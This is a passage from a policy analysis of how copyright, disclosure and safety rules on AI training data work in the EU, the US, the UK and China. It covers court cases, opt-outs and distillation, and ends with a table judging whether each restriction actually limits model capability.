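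The ruling's reach is disputed. ROSS's system returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new, and the court stressed that it wasn't generative AI. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are very few ways to express its idea. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had filed a brief supporting ROSS. Law360, in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, expects lawyers to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. Judges in California and New York, where most of the large cases are, don't have to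 follow the ruling.

### Disclosure

The AI Act also makes developers publish a summary of what they trained on. The Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) describes the template as mandatory, unlike the code of practice. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. A newspaper can probably find its site on such a list, but a novelist whose book was in a pirated collection may not find any mention of it.

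Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has similarly required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether the data was under copyright and whether they bought or licensed it. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets.

A second California bill, AB 412, would let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained on their registered works. The Assembly passed it in 2025, but a Senate committee put it off until 2026. The EFF opposed the bill because startups would struggle to trace the ownership of everything in a web-sized corpus, while large companies could hire people to do it.

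Disclosure rules slightly favour developers that have little to hide. The Apertus team had already published its data, so having to provide a summary adds little burden.

### Safety

Few laws try to make models safer by restricting what they learn. China comes closest, with a 2024 technical standard under which providers of generative AI services should sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The standard's categories of such content are mostly political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so it is better suited to censorship than to keeping weapons knowledge out of a model.

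Europe's code of practice mentions filtering training data as one of several safety measures that developers of the most capable models can take. A developer can sign the code and choose other measures instead. No American law requires companies to remove biology or hacking from their training data, and those that have tried it, such as OpenAI and Moonshot, did so voluntarily.

### Data compared with computing power

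Policymakers trying to control AI development have usually preferred to regulate computing power ("compute"). The EU, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is a good point of control because it can be detected, measured and withheld from particular users, and because a few companies dominate its supply. Data is worse on all four counts, though to different degrees.

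The largest difference is that training data is harder to detect than computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The raw Common Pile would fit on one large hard disk, and the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to transform its student models would take up far less space, so an inspector can't spot a corpus from outside the building. Testing the finished model helps only a little. Jia and Nagaraj needed thousands of books to detect an average effect of Books3, and their method can't prove that a company trained on any particular book.

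A resource is excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it. A government can stop a shipment of chips, and two companies can't have the same chip. Text can be copied any number of times, so after someone posted Books3 online, no court could remove every copy. Owners can still keep text out of every corpus as long as they control access to it, as with a hospital's records or a publisher's paid archive. A website that blocks crawlers at the server can protect future articles but not those already crawled.

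Tokens are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of how useful they are for training. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, nine medical websites had a larger effect than their size would suggest, while a far larger amount of news made no clear difference to general scores. A law that limited developers to ten trillion tokens would count a page of a medical journal the same as a page of shopping listings. Limits on compute have a milder version of this problem, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations.

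The supply of chips depends on a few firms, including those that make chipmaking machines, while millions of people write the web. But some parts of the data supply are concentrated too. Many developers start from Common Crawl, Cloudflare can block crawlers for a large share of websites, and a single web host's default setting produced most of the Czech opt-outs that Lawenda counted.

The output of closed frontier models is the kind of data that most resembles compute, because only a few companies sell it, and they can count every request and close a customer's account. That may be why the American government has taken up distillation more readily than scraping. But the resemblance ends once customers have the output, since they can copy it like any other text.

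Compute is also hard to police. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute honestly, and that developers could get around the thresholds through distillation or by splitting up a training run. Software can identify AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who is trying to hide. Even so, regulators can start by measuring a data centre's electricity use, and they have no similar starting point when looking for a hidden dataset.

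### What good substitutes imply

If developers can easily replace restricted text, a copyright rule reduces capability only slightly. A government can then let authors refuse to have their work used for training without worrying much that its AI industry will produce worse models. For the same reason, the rule can't do much to limit capability. Someone who argues that licensing would hardly hurt AI can't also promise that it would slow dangerous AI down, because both claims depend on how much worse models become without the restricted text.

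The argument depends on how strong the evidence on substitutes is. That evidence is fairly strong for opt-outs, at least in small models. It is more mixed for a rule that allows only openly licensed text, because Comma was weak in everyday knowledge and its developers were short of text.

A permission rule is stricter and removes more training data, but that doesn't make it better at slowing the development of dangerous AI. People worried about dangerous AI mostly worry about hacking, biology and the automation of AI research. The skills behind those come largely from code and science, where the substitutes for restricted data are best. A permission rule could leave a model worse at describing how people fix bicycles and nearly as good at finding flaws in software.

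Good substitutes also weaken authors' bargaining position, a point that supporters of strict rules mention less often. If a model can learn the same facts without a newspaper's articles, its developer has no reason to pay much to train on them. A right to refuse would still have value for authors who don't want to take part, but it would mostly bring income to owners of text that is hard to replace, such as medical publishers, and of news too recent for any model to have learned. Szpunar's approach to chatbot answers could be worth more to newspapers than a right over training, because answering questions about current news requires current reporting.

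The opposite view is that strict rules would be very expensive. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta and published by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, estimates that unrestricted data mining could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. In its central scenario, keeping the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of that gain compared with requiring prior permission, and opt-outs would cost the other €258 billion.

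These figures are hard to reconcile with the experiments. They imply that opt-outs reduce the potential gain by more than a fifth, while the measured effect of opt-outs on general ability is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for prior permission assumes that such a rule would substantially slow AI development, which is the point in dispute. Biga also counts legal uncertainty and the cost of making deals, which no benchmark would measure, so the experiments don't refute the estimate outright. Meta has an obvious interest in the answer, as the Copyright Alliance does in Kupferschmid's claim that licensing is the "backbone" of AI innovation.

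Biga's better argument is that if every owner has a veto, the work of asking them all may prevent anyone from assembling a useful corpus, even when most owners would agree. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons. Lawenda's survey covered 3.4 million websites in five countries. Spending one hour on each to find the owner and agree terms would take one person about 1,900 years of full-time work. Collecting societies, which already license music on behalf of many composers, could greatly reduce this work, but they would have to sign up the owners first.

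### Who bears the cost, and where

A rule can cost the industry as a whole very little and still ruin a small company. Obeying robots.txt costs little, and a university project managed it, but licences are expensive, and OpenAI already has deals with newspapers that block its competitors. The EFF's objection to AB 412 applies more strongly to a law that required payment for all training data. A strict permission requirement could also leave authors with only a few rich buyers, which would do little to improve their terms. Free collections like the Common Pile help startups, which can download them without negotiating, but a startup that wanted medical journals would still need money.

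Restrictions also reduce models' abilities in specialised fields by more than the average. This supports licensing particular collections, or a research exception like the EU's, more than it counts against requiring consent in general. A hospital that wants a model with good medical knowledge can identify the few publishers it needs. A vague rule does the most harm in these fields, because a developer unsure of its rights may leave the journals out without anyone noticing the loss.

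Developers can also avoid a country's rules by training elsewhere. Biga warns that strict rules will drive companies to more permissive countries, and a British case shows how training abroad can matter. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial because it couldn't show that the training happened in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's fallback argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because the model doesn't store the pictures. The judge later let Getty appeal on that point. For now, a company could apparently train a model abroad and sell it in Britain.

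The AI Act is meant to close this gap. According to its preamble, a provider must respect EU opt-outs wherever it trains, so a company that wants European customers couldn't avoid them by training elsewhere. It is less certain that copyright law itself can apply to training outside the EU, and Szpunar devotes a section of his opinion to the question. Tying the rule to European sales reduces the incentive to move training abroad, but it also gives companies more reason to keep their best models out of Europe. If compliance reduces capability as little as the experiments suggest, few companies should find that worthwhile.

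The most serious objection is that current comparisons may understate how much capability is lost by obeying a rule, because other developers don't obey it. Apertus 1.5 and CommonCanvas, for example, both had help from outside models that may have learned from material the two projects' own rules exclude. If every developer had to obey, there would be no new unrestricted models to borrow from. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, text that a model generated from its own corpus was only a partial substitute for more human text, so a universal rule could well reduce capability more than today's comparisons show. The old unrestricted models would still exist, though, and anyone could keep using the open ones.

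### Rules that follow data into other models

Lawmakers could extend restrictions to material derived from the restricted data. If a developer may not train on a book, the rule could also forbid training on a model's rewrite of it, or on the answers of a teacher model trained on it. There is some precedent for applying data restrictions to models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models that it had built from users' pictures. The FTC didn't have to deal with models that another company had trained on the outputs of Everalbum's models.

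Copyright is badly suited to following knowledge through distillation because it protects wording and not facts. Szpunar makes the same point about press articles. A student model that learns from its teacher that Azkaban is a prison has gained knowledge from the Harry Potter novels, but it may not have copied a sentence of them. If the student could recite a chapter, a court would have much stronger evidence of copying. To follow the knowledge itself, a legislature would need to create a new right, and if that right covered facts, it would give publishers protection that copyright has always denied them.

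A safety rule is meant to keep certain facts from a model, so it has to cover those facts wherever they appear. It is easier to test than a consent rule, however, because a regulator can question a model to find out whether it understands dangerous virology, without tracing where the knowledge came from. Questioning the model works badly for consent, because two models can give the same answer when only one of them learned it from the complaining author's book.

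Proving where a model's abilities came from would take three kinds of evidence:

1. A complete record of the training data, including post-training. A summary of web domains isn't enough.
2. Proof that this record produced this particular model. Otherwise a developer could show inspectors a clean corpus and train on another one.
3. The same evidence for every model that wrote, rewrote or graded the training text, and for the models behind those. A student with three teachers, each of which had three teachers of its own, has twelve ancestors to check.

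Developers can already supply the first if they want to, as the Apertus team did. The second would need something like cryptographic proof of training, which would show mathematically that a given training run produced a given model. Ansari lists this among the least mature of the technologies that AI treaties would need, and estimates that it would take up to four years of research and another four to come into wide enough use. The third can't be supplied when one of the ancestors is a model like Qwen, whose owner hasn't published its pretraining data.

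Disclosure rules are a modest start. Under the EU template, developers report whether they trained on synthetic data and which models generated it. Under AB 2013, they report only whether they used synthetic data. Those disclosures would let a buyer see that a "fully licensed" model was trained on the output of an unlicensed one. But they depend on the developer's honesty, and a developer can't report chatbot answers that it unknowingly collected from the web.

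For companies trying to stop distillation, the best evidence is their own records of what each customer asked. Anthropic used such records in its accusations. Proving that a customer trained a model on the answers would again require access to that customer's training data.

### Which restrictions hold

In the table, a restriction holds if developers who obey it can't get the same ability from a substitute.

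| Restriction | Aim | Main substitute | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website opt-outs | Consent | Copies and retellings on other sites | Hardly at all for general knowledge; partly for medicine |
| Openly licensed text only | Consent and payment | Free code, science and government text, used several times | Partly: everyday knowledge suffers, but coding doesn't at equal budgets |
| No pirated books | Payment | Bought copies of the same books | No |
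| No art in an image model's pretraining | Consent | A few of the artist's pictures, added later | No |
| No recognisable press articles in chatbot answers | Payment | The same facts in other words | For the wording, but not the facts |
| Published summaries of training data | Disclosure | None needed, since nothing is removed | Doesn't apply |
| Bans on distillation | Protecting the teacher's owner | Open models and practice on checkable tasks | Partly, but nobody has measured the delay |
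| Dangerous biology filtered out | Safety | Documents supplied by the user, or further training | Yes for recalled facts in small models, until someone supplies the text or retrains the model |
| Hacking filtered out | Safety | General programming skill | Mostly not |
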